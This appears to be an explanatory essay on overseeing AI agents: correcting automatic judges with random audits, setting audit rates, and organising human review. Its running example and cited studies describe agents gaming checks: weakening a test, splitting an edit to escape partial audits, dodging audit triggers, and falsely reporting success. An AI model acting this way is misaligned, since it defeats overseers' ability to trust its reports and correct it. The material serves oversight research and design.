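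Hindsight worked here because the chatbot couldn't change the facts the shopper learned afterwards. It could persuade a customer to buy the wrong television, but the simulation took the television's features from a fixed list, whatever the chatbot had said about them. In the loan task, by contrast, the agent's summary influenced the decision that determined its approval, and the score favoured using nationality. Showing that result to an evaluator rewarded the agent for hiding nationality more effectively.

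The engineer can apply the same distinction at action 33. If the agent explains that the wider limit allows for rounding, the engineer could check an invoice that now passes against accounts the agent can't edit. A wrong total would show that the explanation is false. If the engineer saw only that the test now passes, the edit would look better in hindsight. Even with secure accounts, the engineer could miss harm that the accounts don't record, such as a leaked customer list.

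The firm can also let the engineer learn from real outcomes, as long as those outcomes don't directly set the approvals. Suppose the 30-day reconciliations show that one date conversion fails more often than the other. The engineer could investigate, find that it swaps the day and month in some records, and approve of the other conversion from then on. The agent would then learn something the engineer hadn't foreseen, but only after the engineer had understood it. If the engineer instead copied the success rates into the approvals, the firm would be back to ordinary training on outcomes, which rewards any trick that raises those rates.

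## Audit a random sample to correct an automatic judge

The firm's engineer can't review every migration in detail, so an automatic judge may do most of the grading. Judges make mistakes, more often on some kinds of run than on others. The engineer can correct for this by auditing a random sample of runs, and a fairly small sample is enough to estimate an agent's success rate. The corrected grades are harder to use for training because they are very noisy.

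### Judges miss more successes on long runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 automatic judges with those of experts on 1,302 runs in which four language models carried out tasks on websites. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it marked as successes were ones the experts had labeled failures.

The judges often accepted the agent's own account. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge praised it for the purchase.

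*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis that sorts these runs by length. One judge recognised 84% of the successes in the shortest third of runs and 18% in the longest third. Two other judges fell from about 88% to 36% and 48%. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun the analysis, and it doesn't show that length causes the errors, since long runs may also involve harder tasks. The judges used models from 2024, so current ones may do better.

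### An error rate measured on one agent misleads on another

The usual way to correct a judge is to measure its error rates once, on a sample of runs that people have labelled. Let s be the share of successes that the judge passes and f the share of failures that it passes. If it passes a share p of a new agent's runs, the corrected success rate is

(p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge passes 84% of short successful migrations, 18% of long successful ones and 10% of failures. Two versions of the billing agent each succeed half the time. In the old version, 80% of the successes are short. The new version checks its work more thoroughly, so 80% of its successes are long.

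For the old version, s is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.708. The judge passes 40.4% of its runs, and the formula correctly gives 0.304 / 0.608 = 50%. The judge passes 20.6% of the new version's runs. If the firm still uses the old error rates, the formula gives 0.106 / 0.608 = 17%, and the firm would conclude that an equally good agent had become far worse.

The runs that Lù and colleagues collected include a real example. On one set of web tasks, the experts found that an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded 42.3% of the time and one based on Qwen2.5-VL 33.3% of the time. A GPT-4o judge estimated these rates at 50.0% and 52.6%, which reverses the agents' order. The fixed correction can't restore the correct order, because it always gives the higher estimate to the agent that the judge passes more often.

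Training can also change a judge's error rates by making a rare error common (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

Asking the judge several times doesn't solve the problem. By Ameur and colleagues' reasoning, a majority vote pushes each accuracy further from 50%. If the answers are independent, a majority vote of three would raise the share of short successes the judge recognises from 84% to 93%, but lower the share of long successes it recognises from 18% to 9%.

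The firm could measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of run, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 kinds of run, defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 labelled runs, only 21% of the new agent's runs belonged to kinds with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labelled runs, 81% did, but the estimated success rate was still off by an average of 7.7 percentage points.

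Labeling more of the old agent's runs may not help either. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) show that collecting more runs from an old agent can't provide data on situations it never reaches. They propose new trials aimed at those situations.

### Add the human correction, divided by the audit rate

The judge's own records can't reveal its mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that if an automatic check accepts some wrong answers, its training records look exactly as they would if every accepted answer were right. Finding the mistakes therefore requires another source of information, such as human audits of the new agent's own runs.

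The overseer proceeds as follows:

1. The judge gives every run a grade between 0 and 1.
2. A random draw sends each run to the engineer with a known probability, q.
3. The engineer gives each audited run a verdict of 0 or 1.
4. The overseer calculates a corrected grade for every run and averages them.

If the engineer doesn't audit a run, its corrected grade is the judge's grade. If the engineer does, it is

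judge's grade + (engineer's verdict − judge's grade) / q

Suppose a migration failed but the judge gave it 0.9, and q is 10%. If the engineer doesn't audit it, the corrected grade is 0.9. If the engineer does, it is 0.9 + (0 − 0.9) / 0.1 = −8.1. The average over the random draw is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−8.1) = 0

which is the right answer. Each audited run stands in for about ten similar ones, so its correction counts ten times. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Using a model's predictions for every case and human labels for a few to correct them is known as prediction-powered inference.

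The corrected grade has a standard deviation of 2.7 in this example, so it is a very unreliable measure of any one run. If the engineer has audited the run, their verdict is a better guide to it than −8.1. The noise averages out over many runs, and it is smaller when the judge's error is smaller. If the migration had succeeded, the judge's 0.9 would have been wrong by only 0.1, and the standard deviation would have been 0.3.

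An accurate judge therefore reduces the number of audits needed. Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 migrations, half of them succeed, and the engineer audits about 100. Using only the engineer's verdicts, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the judge gives pass-or-fail grades and is wrong on 10% of runs, the corrected average has a standard error of 3.4 points, about the same as 217 human verdicts alone would give. If the judge is wrong on 25% of runs, the standard error is 5 points again, and a worse judge raises it further.

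The overseer can limit this problem by replacing the judge's grade with a prediction of the engineer's verdict, based on the judge's grade, the run's length and earlier audits. If the judge turns out to be useless on long runs, predictions for those runs will give its grade less weight. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that the corrected average stays unbiased even if the overseer keeps updating the prediction method, provided the overseer fixes each run's prediction before the random draw that decides whether to audit it.

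The correction works even if the judge is inaccurate, but the audit must be random. Every run must have some chance of selection, and the overseer must know that chance. An audit doesn't meet this condition if an engineer just picks runs that look suspicious, though it may catch misconduct that a random sample would miss. The method also treats the engineer's verdict as correct, so any systematic error in the audits carries over into the estimate.

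### How the two corrections compare

Ameur and colleagues compared the methods 250 times on four simulated agents. They gave the fixed correction an advantage by supplying it with the judge's exact average error rates. The audits in the table's second row focused on runs whose human verdict was hard to predict.

| Method | Average error | Largest bias for any agent | 95% intervals that contained the true rate |
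|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed correction | 16.8 points | 24.5 points | 1.6% |
| Audits at a uniform rate | 2.3 points | under 0.3 points | 93.9% |
| Audits concentrated on uncertain runs | 2.1 points | under 0.3 points | 95.0% |

The fixed correction never ranked all four agents correctly, while both kinds of audit usually did. In the separate simulation with 48 kinds of run, auditing a random 12% of the new agent's runs kept the average error between 1.8 and 2.0 points.

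These are simulations, partly based on real data, in which the human verdicts were always right. They strongly support the mathematics but can't show how large the benefit would be with real agents and current judges.

The intervals also assume that the runs are independent. If the firm tests its agent on ten databases from each of 40 clients, a quirk in one client's records could affect all ten of that client's runs. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues compared eight equally good agents on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference 18.8% of the time. Treating each project as the unit of analysis reduced this to 3.5%.

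### Audit more where the human verdict is hard to predict

If the engineer's verdict is almost certain in advance, an audit adds little information. Let m be the predicted chance that the engineer would pass a run, given everything the overseer knows before the audit. The standard deviation of the verdict is then

σ = √(m(1 − m))

For a fixed number of audits, the estimate is most precise when each run's audit rate is proportional to σ, within limits:

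q = λσ, but never below a chosen minimum or above 1

The overseer sets λ so that the number of audits fits the budget. Suppose the overseer can audit 10% of runs. Half of the runs have an m of 0.5, so σ is 0.5. The other half have an m of 0.98, so σ is 0.14. The best audit rates are 15.6% for the first half and 4.4% for the second. These rates lower the variance of the estimated success rate by about 23% compared with auditing 10% of each half.

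The overseer has to learn m from earlier audits, because the judge's own uncertainty may be a poor guide to what to audit. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several rules for choosing what to audit, using simulated data with three judges. Auditing more of the cases where the judges' average score was near 0.5 worked about as well as auditing at random, and auditing more of the cases where the judges disagreed was markedly worse. A rule that learned from past audits needed 10.4% fewer human labels than random auditing.

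The gain from varying the audit rate can also be too small to matter. In a test by Ameur and colleagues, auditing at a uniform rate gave a variance only 7.7% higher than the best possible rule did. With 20,000 runs, a rule learned from a first round of audits did no better than the uniform rate, and it took 500,000 runs to get within 2% of the lowest possible variance. A firm with a few hundred migrations may as well audit at a uniform rate.

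The minimum rate protects the estimate against the judge's confident mistakes. Suppose the judge assigns a very high probability of success to migrations with a weakened invoice test, and earlier audits included no such run. The predicted σ will then be close to zero. Without a minimum, the engineer would never audit these runs, and no number of audits elsewhere would correct the error. The minimum also limits noise. A run with an audit rate of 1% has its correction multiplied by 100, while a minimum rate of 5% caps the multiplier at 20.

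### Check the results as they arrive

An overseer will want to look at the results after every few audits and stop once they seem clear. Ordinary 95% intervals don't allow for this, because each look is another chance to mistake a random fluctuation for a real result. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 series of 3,000 runs and recalculated the ordinary interval after every run. Only 53.5% of the series had intervals that all contained the true success rate.

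A confidence sequence is a series of intervals designed so that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true value, however often someone looks. One way to build it uses imaginary bets. To test whether the agent's success rate could be 60%, the overseer starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next corrected grade will be above or below 0.6. After each run, the money changes by the factor

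1 + b × (corrected grade − 0.6)

where b is the size of the bet, positive for a bet on higher grades and negative for a bet on lower ones. If the true rate is 60%, the bets are fair, because the corrected grades average 0.6. The chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is then at most 1 in 20. If it does, the overseer rules out 60%. The interval consists of all the rates that the overseer hasn't ruled out in this way.

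The minimum audit rate also limits b. With a rate of 10%, a corrected grade can be as low as −9, so b has to stay below 0.1 or one audit could leave the overseer with a negative balance. Ameur and colleagues divide the money among bets of several sizes in both directions. In 99.5% of their 200 series, every interval contained the true rate.

The drawback is wider intervals. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 10,000 cases and about 2,000 human labels, the interval was about 5.4 points wide at the end, compared with 3.4 points for an interval calculated only once. But an overseer who can stop early may save labels. Gao and colleagues also measured how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. Their method reached an interval 10 points wide after about 870 human labels, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

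The guarantee covers one fixed agent on independently drawn tasks. If the firm retrains the billing agent, it has to start a new sequence, because the success rate it is estimating has changed.

### Use the corrected grade as a training reward

The firm might also want to train the agent on the corrected grades. Suppose a migration has failed and the judge would give it 0.2, but the agent can raise that grade to 0.9 by weakening the invoice test at action 33. This edit would increase the agent's reward by 0.7 if the grades were uncorrected. With corrected grades, the average reward is zero with or without the edit, because the correction cancels whatever grade the judge gives.

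The basic policy gradient's update is proportional to the reward, so the average update is the same as if the engineer had audited every run, provided the agent can't influence or predict the audits. Researchers have tested closely related rewards, but not this exact one on long office tasks.

A fixed correction doesn't have this property. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) measured a judge's error rates on separate tasks and used the formula (grade − f) / (s − f) as the reward. Agents trained this way had a success rate 5.1 points higher than agents trained on the judge's raw grades. But the formula only shifts and stretches the grade. If s is 0.8 and f is 0.1, every pass earns a reward of 1.29, even if the agent got it by fooling the judge.

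With random audits, fooling the judge doesn't raise the agent's average reward, but it does slow learning. In the example, the edit raises the standard deviation of the reward from 0.6 to 2.7. If half of all runs fail and the agent gets the judge to pass every failed run, the corrected reward has 19 times the variance of the engineer's own verdicts, so estimating the success rate with the same precision would take 19 times as many runs.

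Developers often limit extreme rewards to keep training stable, and this breaks the guarantee. Suppose they replace any reward below −1 with −1. The failed migration that fooled the judge now earns, on average,

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.71

so the agent again has a strong reason to fool the judge.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has a similar effect. Suppose all eight runs in a group fail and fool the judge, and the engineer audits one. The audited run gets a reward of −8.1 and the other seven get 0.9 each. After the division, the audited run has an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others has +0.35. If the audited run's reward were −80, the advantages would be the same. The division therefore prevents a low audit rate from producing a proportionally larger penalty, and the seven unaudited failures still get a positive advantage.

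Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested audited rewards on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could pass the automatic check by changing the target in its own file. Training began with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that already did this in about a quarter of its attempts. The researchers ran a reliable check on 28% of the attempts that passed the automatic one, and divided the correction for each false pass it found by 0.28.

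The corrected reward reduced gaming to below 1% of attempts, but only when the researchers left out the division by the standard deviation and also set the average reward for a false pass well below that of an ordinary failure. When they put the division back, the agent still gamed the check in 19% of attempts near the end of training. When they gave false passes the same average reward as ordinary failures, the setting closest to the formula for the migration, the figure was 15%. The 19% and 15% results each come from a single training run.

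Noise also reduced accuracy. On new puzzles, models trained with the successful version were 6.1 to 11.8 points less accurate than models trained with a deliberately biased method. That method audits whole groups of attempts, starting with those that had the fewest passes, and gives each false pass a fixed penalty without dividing it by the audit rate. Models trained with every pass audited came within about two points of those trained with the biased method, so noise from partial audits probably caused most of the gap. Li and colleagues say that common training techniques such as gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, also break the guarantee.

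Another experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot using scores from an inaccurate model and audited some of its answers with a better one. Audited answers got the better model's score, minus a penalty if the first model had overrated them by too much. The researchers raised the penalty when audits were rarer, keeping the audit rate times the penalty constant. A separate judge then compared each trained chatbot's answers with those it gave before this training. The trained chatbot won 66.6% of comparisons with no audits, 67.2% with 2% of answers audited and heavy penalties, and 71.4% with 20% audited and light penalties. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two audit rates to noise, because with rare audits a few heavily penalized answers dominated each update.

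They also tried auditing only answers that the first scoring model rated much higher than a third model did. Per audit, this was about as effective as choosing at random, but the chatbot may have begun to adapt to it. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit, though this could be chance. When audits are random and every run is equally likely to be selected, an agent has no threshold to learn to stay below.

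## Set the audit rate for rare or deliberate misconduct

With 100 random audits, the firm can estimate the billing agent's success rate to within about 10 percentage points. But if the agent weakens the invoice test in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 audited runs will contain an example. The firm must therefore work out how many audits it needs to find rare misconduct, and whether audits will also discourage such misconduct.

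### How many audits it takes to find one case

Suppose a share a of runs contains a bad action, and an auditor who reads such a run notices the problem with probability b. The chance that n random audits find at least one case is

P = 1 − (1 − ab)ⁿ

If a is 1% and the auditor never misses anything, 60 audits find at least one case 45% of the time and 300 audits do so 95% of the time. If the auditor misses half of the bad actions, reaching 95% takes 600 audits.

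The number of audits the firm needs hardly depends on its total number of runs, as long as it audits only a small part of them. An agent that completes 100,000 migrations needs about 600 audits, or 0.6% of its runs, and one that completes a million needs about the same number.

The auditor could also read a few actions from many runs. Reading 4 random actions out of 40 in each of 3,000 runs comes to 12,000 actions, the same as reading 300 whole runs. If each bad run contains one bad action that anyone would recognise on sight, the partial audit has a 0.1% chance of finding one in any given run. Over 3,000 runs, the chance of finding at least one is 95%, the same as for the whole-run audit. The partial audit does better if bad runs contain several bad actions, because it samples ten times as many runs.

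Partial auditing does much worse if the misconduct is visible only when actions are read together. Suppose the agent again splits its edit to the invoice test between actions 15 and 33. An auditor who reads 4 of the 40 actions sees both in 0.8% of such runs. If 1% of runs are affected, there is only a 21% chance that at least one of 3,000 partial audits includes both actions. Partial audits also take longer per action, because the auditor has to work out what the agent was doing at each point.

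### What a clean audit proves

If 300 audits find nothing, the agent may never misbehave, or the sample may have missed the cases. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which 300 clean audits would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − a)ⁿ = 0.05, so a ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 300 clean audits the firm can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs contain a bad action. If the auditor misses half of those runs, the limit doubles to 2%.

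Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, used the exact form of the rule to test whether a research agent's result depended on its experiments. They gave fresh agents the same starting information without the experimental results, and none of 96 attempts matched the original score. At the stricter confidence level of 99%, the true success rate could be as high as 4.68%. If that rate were 1%, 96 attempts would include at least one success only 61.9% of the time.

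The rule is very demanding for severe harms. The firm would need 30,000 clean audits to show that the agent leaks customer data in fewer than one run in 10,000. Retraining the agent would restart the count, as with a confidence sequence.

### When a violation stops paying

The firm may also want audits to make misconduct unprofitable. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats an offence as a choice under uncertainty. A person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what they could get by other means. For someone who cares only about the average result, and who loses the gain when caught, a violation doesn't pay if

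p × penalty > (1 − p) × gain

where p is the chance of getting caught. If the firm audits 5% of runs and auditors notice half of the violations, p is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The penalty must then exceed 0.975 / 0.025 = 39 times the gain. In Becker's own formula the offender keeps the gain even when caught, which raises the threshold to 40.

The chance of detecting a problem depends on the number of runs audited, but deterrence depends on the share audited. Auditing 600 of 100,000 migrations would probably expose a problem affecting 1% of them, but would do little to deter violations. At that 0.6% audit rate, the penalty would have to exceed 332 times the gain from a violation to deter it.

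In Becker's model, if offenders respond only to the average penalty, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves the state money on police and courts. The cheapest policy would then be to convict very few offenders and punish them very severely. But people with judicial experience commonly believe that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In the model, this means that offenders like taking risks, so a rare, severe punishment deters them less than a frequent, milder one with the same average penalty.

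A rare, severe penalty makes the training signal noisy. Suppose weakening the test earns 1 in a run that would otherwise earn 0, and the firm sets the penalty at 49. The violation earns 0.975 × 1 − 0.025 × 49 = −0.25 on average, so training should discourage it. But on average, 39 in 40 violations earn +1 and one earns −49. The standard deviation is 7.8, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary pass-or-fail outcome at a 50% success rate. The expected average lies two standard errors below zero only after about 3,900 violations. If the firm audited every run and still noticed only half of the violations, a penalty of 1.5 would give the same average, and 100 violations would be enough.

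There is also an even chance that the first 27 violations all go unpunished, and by then the agent may have made a habit of weakening the test. If rewards could not fall below −1, the penalty would again be ineffective, because a violation would earn 0.95 on average. The firm can remove the incentive for gaming with few audits, but the training signal then becomes much less stable. This calculation fits the chatbot experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, where auditing 2% of answers with heavy penalties achieved almost nothing.

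### Why both sides randomise

Becker's condition takes the audit rate as given, but a firm may cut its audits when they find nothing. Inspection games model both sides' choices. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a simple game in which an individual chooses whether to violate a rule and an inspector chooses whether to inspect. An inspection catches a violation only some of the time. If the inspector never inspects, the individual violates. If the inspector always inspects and the penalty is large enough, the individual complies, and the inspections waste money. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both choose at random, so some violations continue.

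Suppose an audit costs the firm $200, finding a violation saves $40,000, and auditors notice half of the violations. An audit pays for itself only if more than 1% of runs contain a violation, because 0.01 × 0.5 × $40,000 = $200. If the rate falls below 1%, a firm that considers only costs will cut its audits, and violations will become profitable again. Doubling the penalty would roughly halve the equilibrium audit rate but leave the violation rate at 1%.

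The firm can do better by committing to an audit rate and keeping to it even when the audits find nothing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses this kind of commitment in a game where an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a longer period and the other side can count them as they happen. If the inspector commits in advance to the right random schedule, the other side obeys the rules until the inspections run out, then violates them at every opportunity.

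Suppose the engineer has one audit to use in ten weeks, the audit always catches a violation in progress, and the penalty equals the gain. By von Stengel's formula, the engineer should audit in the first week with probability 1/11. If the audit is still available, the probability rises to 1/10 in the second week, and so on to 1/3 in the ninth and 1 in the tenth. Once the engineer has used the audit, the agent can cheat safely, and there is a 9 in 11 chance that this happens before the last week. The firm can avoid this by making a separate random draw for every run, with the same probability however many audits it has already done, so that an agent can never know that the audits are over.

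### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested the threat of audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. The state audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken chose villages at random, grouped by subdistrict, and told them before construction began that the agency would certainly audit their projects. Auditors would read the results aloud at a public village meeting.

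To measure theft independently of the audits, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. The research team surveyed local prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost with what each village had reported. In villages without the threat, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main road materials and labour was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with it. That 8.5-point difference just misses the usual 5% significance level. A broader measure that includes structures such as culverts and retaining walls was 9.1 points lower with the threat, which is significant.

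The threat seems to have mattered more than the visits. Auditors visited some villages during construction and others only after Olken's engineers had taken their measurements, and missing spending was about the same in both. But even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was still missing. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts or improper tendering, and rarely proved theft. The threat had its largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, with missing spending falling to an estimated 6%.

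The audits may also have shifted corruption into hiring, because auditors checked the accounts and the construction but not who got the jobs. In villages facing an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road. The average for all households was 30%. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that officials replaced theft with jobs for relatives, since they may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

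Olken doesn't think governments have to audit everything. *Crushing Corruption* (Conner, 2007) reports that he expects a prominent letter announcing a 20% chance of an audit would also make people more accountable. The experiment didn't test this, because it compared only audit rates of 4% and 100%.

### Who checks the auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied what happens when the auditors themselves have a reason to lie. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes:

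- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of real measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the independent engineers found that 59% did. Most of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would pass without attracting attention. In the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants in the new one. Plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants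 improved most.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without the repeated readings, for instance, a plant could pay its randomly assigned auditor to lie.

### What a trained agent has in common with a village official

Both experiments show that the audit rate matters less than the chance of finding and acting on a violation. If the firm's engineer checks only that the agent's log is complete, auditing every run will do little to reduce tampering. Training reinforces whatever still earns a reward, so it can also push misconduct into areas that audits ignore, just as the village officials may have shifted theirs to jobs. The team that trains the agent shouldn't choose the agent's judge, because it has a reason to prefer the most lenient one. The firm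 can guard against this by rechecking a random share of the verdicts.

The effect of a warning is much less likely to carry over. The Indonesian villages changed their behaviour after an announcement, before any auditor arrived, but a policy gradient responds only to rewards that runs have received. If the agent never weakens the test during training, or does so without getting caught, the planned penalty has no effect. Writing "we audit 5% of runs" in the agent's instructions might change its behaviour, since it has learned from human writing about audits. But it might then behave well only when its instructions mention audits, so the firm would have to test it without the warning.

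Re-election, shame and loss of income also have no direct equivalent for an AI agent. Once training ends, the agent learns from an audit only if someone uses the result to retrain it. The firm can still use the audit to repair the damage, restrict the agent's access or withdraw the agent.

### Random, risk-based and mixed selection

Random audits waste much of the engineer's time on harmless runs. With risk-based selection, the firm audits the runs that look most likely to contain a violation, such as those that edit a test file. This finds more violations at first, but an agent in training can learn to avoid whatever triggers an audit.

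Suppose the agent completes 1,000 migrations, ten of which contain a violation, and the engineer can audit 100. A risk rule flags 100 runs, including eight of the ten violations. Under mixed selection, the engineer audits 50 random flagged runs and 50 random unflagged ones. The table shows the average number of violations in the audited sample before and after the agent learns to cheat without triggering the flag. It also gives the penalty, as a multiple of the gain, above which a violation leaves the agent worse off on average if auditors notice half the violations in the runs they audit.

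| Selection | Violations audited at first | After the agent avoids the flag | Penalty in flagged runs | Penalty in unflagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 19 | 19 |
| Risk-based | 8.0 | 0 | 1 | No penalty is enough |
| Mixed | 4.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 35 |

Risk-based selection allows a small, stable penalty in flagged runs, but violations in other runs carry no penalty. Keeping the selection rule secret may not help for long, because the agent can learn from its rewards which kinds of violation go unpunished. The false readings just below Gujarat's pollution limit show how people respond to a known threshold.

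Once the agent has learned to avoid the flag, mixed selection finds fewer violations than random selection with the same budget, but its random audits can still show that the rule has stopped working. If violations start to appear in unflagged runs, the firm can update the rule and move more of its audits to those runs. The firm also needs the random audits to correct a judge's average grade. It should make the random draw after each run ends, so that nothing in the run can reveal whether an audit will follow.

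### Check where errors would spread

An overseer also has to choose when to check within a run, because an early mistake can ruin everything built on it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, propose a rule for teams of language-model agents that pass work to one another. They give each piece of work a weight:

weight = rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced it × (1 + number of later pieces that depend on it)

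The method then places checks one at a time, putting each one where it would stop the most unchecked weight from reaching later work. At each check, an auditor model reads everything since the previous check on that path. If the auditor finds a problem, the system redoes only the affected part.

In a single chain of 40 actions, where each builds on the one before and the agent has had no recent audit, the rule puts the first check at action 17. A check at action 1 would cover too little work, and one at action 40 would come too late to protect anything. The next two checks go at actions 8 and 27.

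Wang and colleagues tested the rule on teams in which a fifth of the agents were told to insert false information. On 150 reasoning questions, this sabotage cut accuracy from 92.0% to 39.3%. Auditing 40% of the possible points raised accuracy to 86.0% when the rule chose the points and 82.0% when they were chosen at random, a difference of six questions. Auditing every point raised it to 89.3% but used 38% more computation than the rule did. On a task where agents propose research ideas, the rule scored 0.902 out of 1 and random placement scored 0.821.

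More checks also produced more false alarms. In teams with no saboteurs, auditors wrongly reported a problem in 4.7% of the reasoning questions when they checked 40% of the points, and in 12% when they checked all of them. False alarms matter most when violations are rare. If 1% of runs contain a violation and auditors notice half of those, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces about ten false accusations for every correct one. Training with a penalty 39 times the gain would then impose that penalty mostly on honest runs.

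The saboteurs in these tests didn't learn from the audits, but a trained agent might learn where the checks fall, because the rule places them predictably. Hiding between checks is harder, though, because the auditor reads everything since the last one. The weights also measure only how far an error could spread through later work. If the billing agent emails the customer list to a stranger, none of its later actions depend on that email, so the email gets one of the lowest weights in the run. The firm would have to check every outgoing message separately, regardless of its weight.

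## Organise human review

The audit calculations assumed that auditors notice half of the violations in the runs they read. The actual share depends on how the firm organises their work. The engineer could approve each of the billing agent's 40 actions before it happens, approve a plan before the agent starts, or review the run afterwards. People tend to grade finished work by how it turned out, so knowing whether the invoices reconciled can affect a reviewer's judgement.

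### Approve each action, a plan or a finished run

Approving each action can stop a harmful command before it does any damage, but the engineer has to make 40 decisions per migration. If 1% of runs contain one bad action, the engineer sees about 4,000 prompts for every one they should refuse. Approving a plan takes one decision. The engineer might notice from the plan that the agent intends to skip the backup, but the plan won't include an edit to the invoice test that the agent only thinks of at action 33. By reviewing a finished run, the engineer can see how the edits at actions 15 and 33 fit together, but it's too late to stop an email that leaked the customer list.

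People seem to read plans more carefully than prompts about single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. These figures don't prove that users are careless with prompts, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. Someone may also reject a plan just because they want a different design. But 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which suggests that many don't want to read each one.

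Anthropic also tested people's attention by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that checks commands before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands.

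The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so they would have added almost nothing to it. If both had checked every command, together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones. The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An engineer who approves every action would reach the fiftieth prompt during the second migration.

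The study has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a live billing database. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether some people reliably catch such commands. Part of the decline over a session may come from differences in who saw the late prompts, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, a week before making it the default for many users. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but engineers protecting their own systems may do much better than 13.6%.

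The study didn't measure false alarms either, because every planted command was dangerous. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions sampled from employees' ordinary work. At that rate, it would interrupt about one migration in seven for no reason. It also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, mostly because it treated a vague instruction as permission. Anthropic concluded that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

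The billing firm can combine these methods. It can block the agent from editing the invoice test, so nobody has to spot the edit among thousands of prompts. The engineer can approve the plan and then only the few irreversible actions, such as deleting the old database or emailing customers. An automatic classifier can check the other actions as they happen, and reviewers can read a sample of finished runs.

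### How approving actions wears people down

Users who face a constant stream of prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent also erodes the skills that supervision requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less its operator practises, even though the operator still has to take over in the hardest cases. An engineer who no longer writes date conversions may become worse at noticing a bad one.

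Overseers also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer who made the second assumption would approve the migration even though the agent had weakened the invoice test.

These habits can also affect training. If developers reward an agent whenever a user clicks "approve", tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent will then produce more of them, and the next review will be even less careful. The firm therefore shouldn't treat these clicks as foresight approval.

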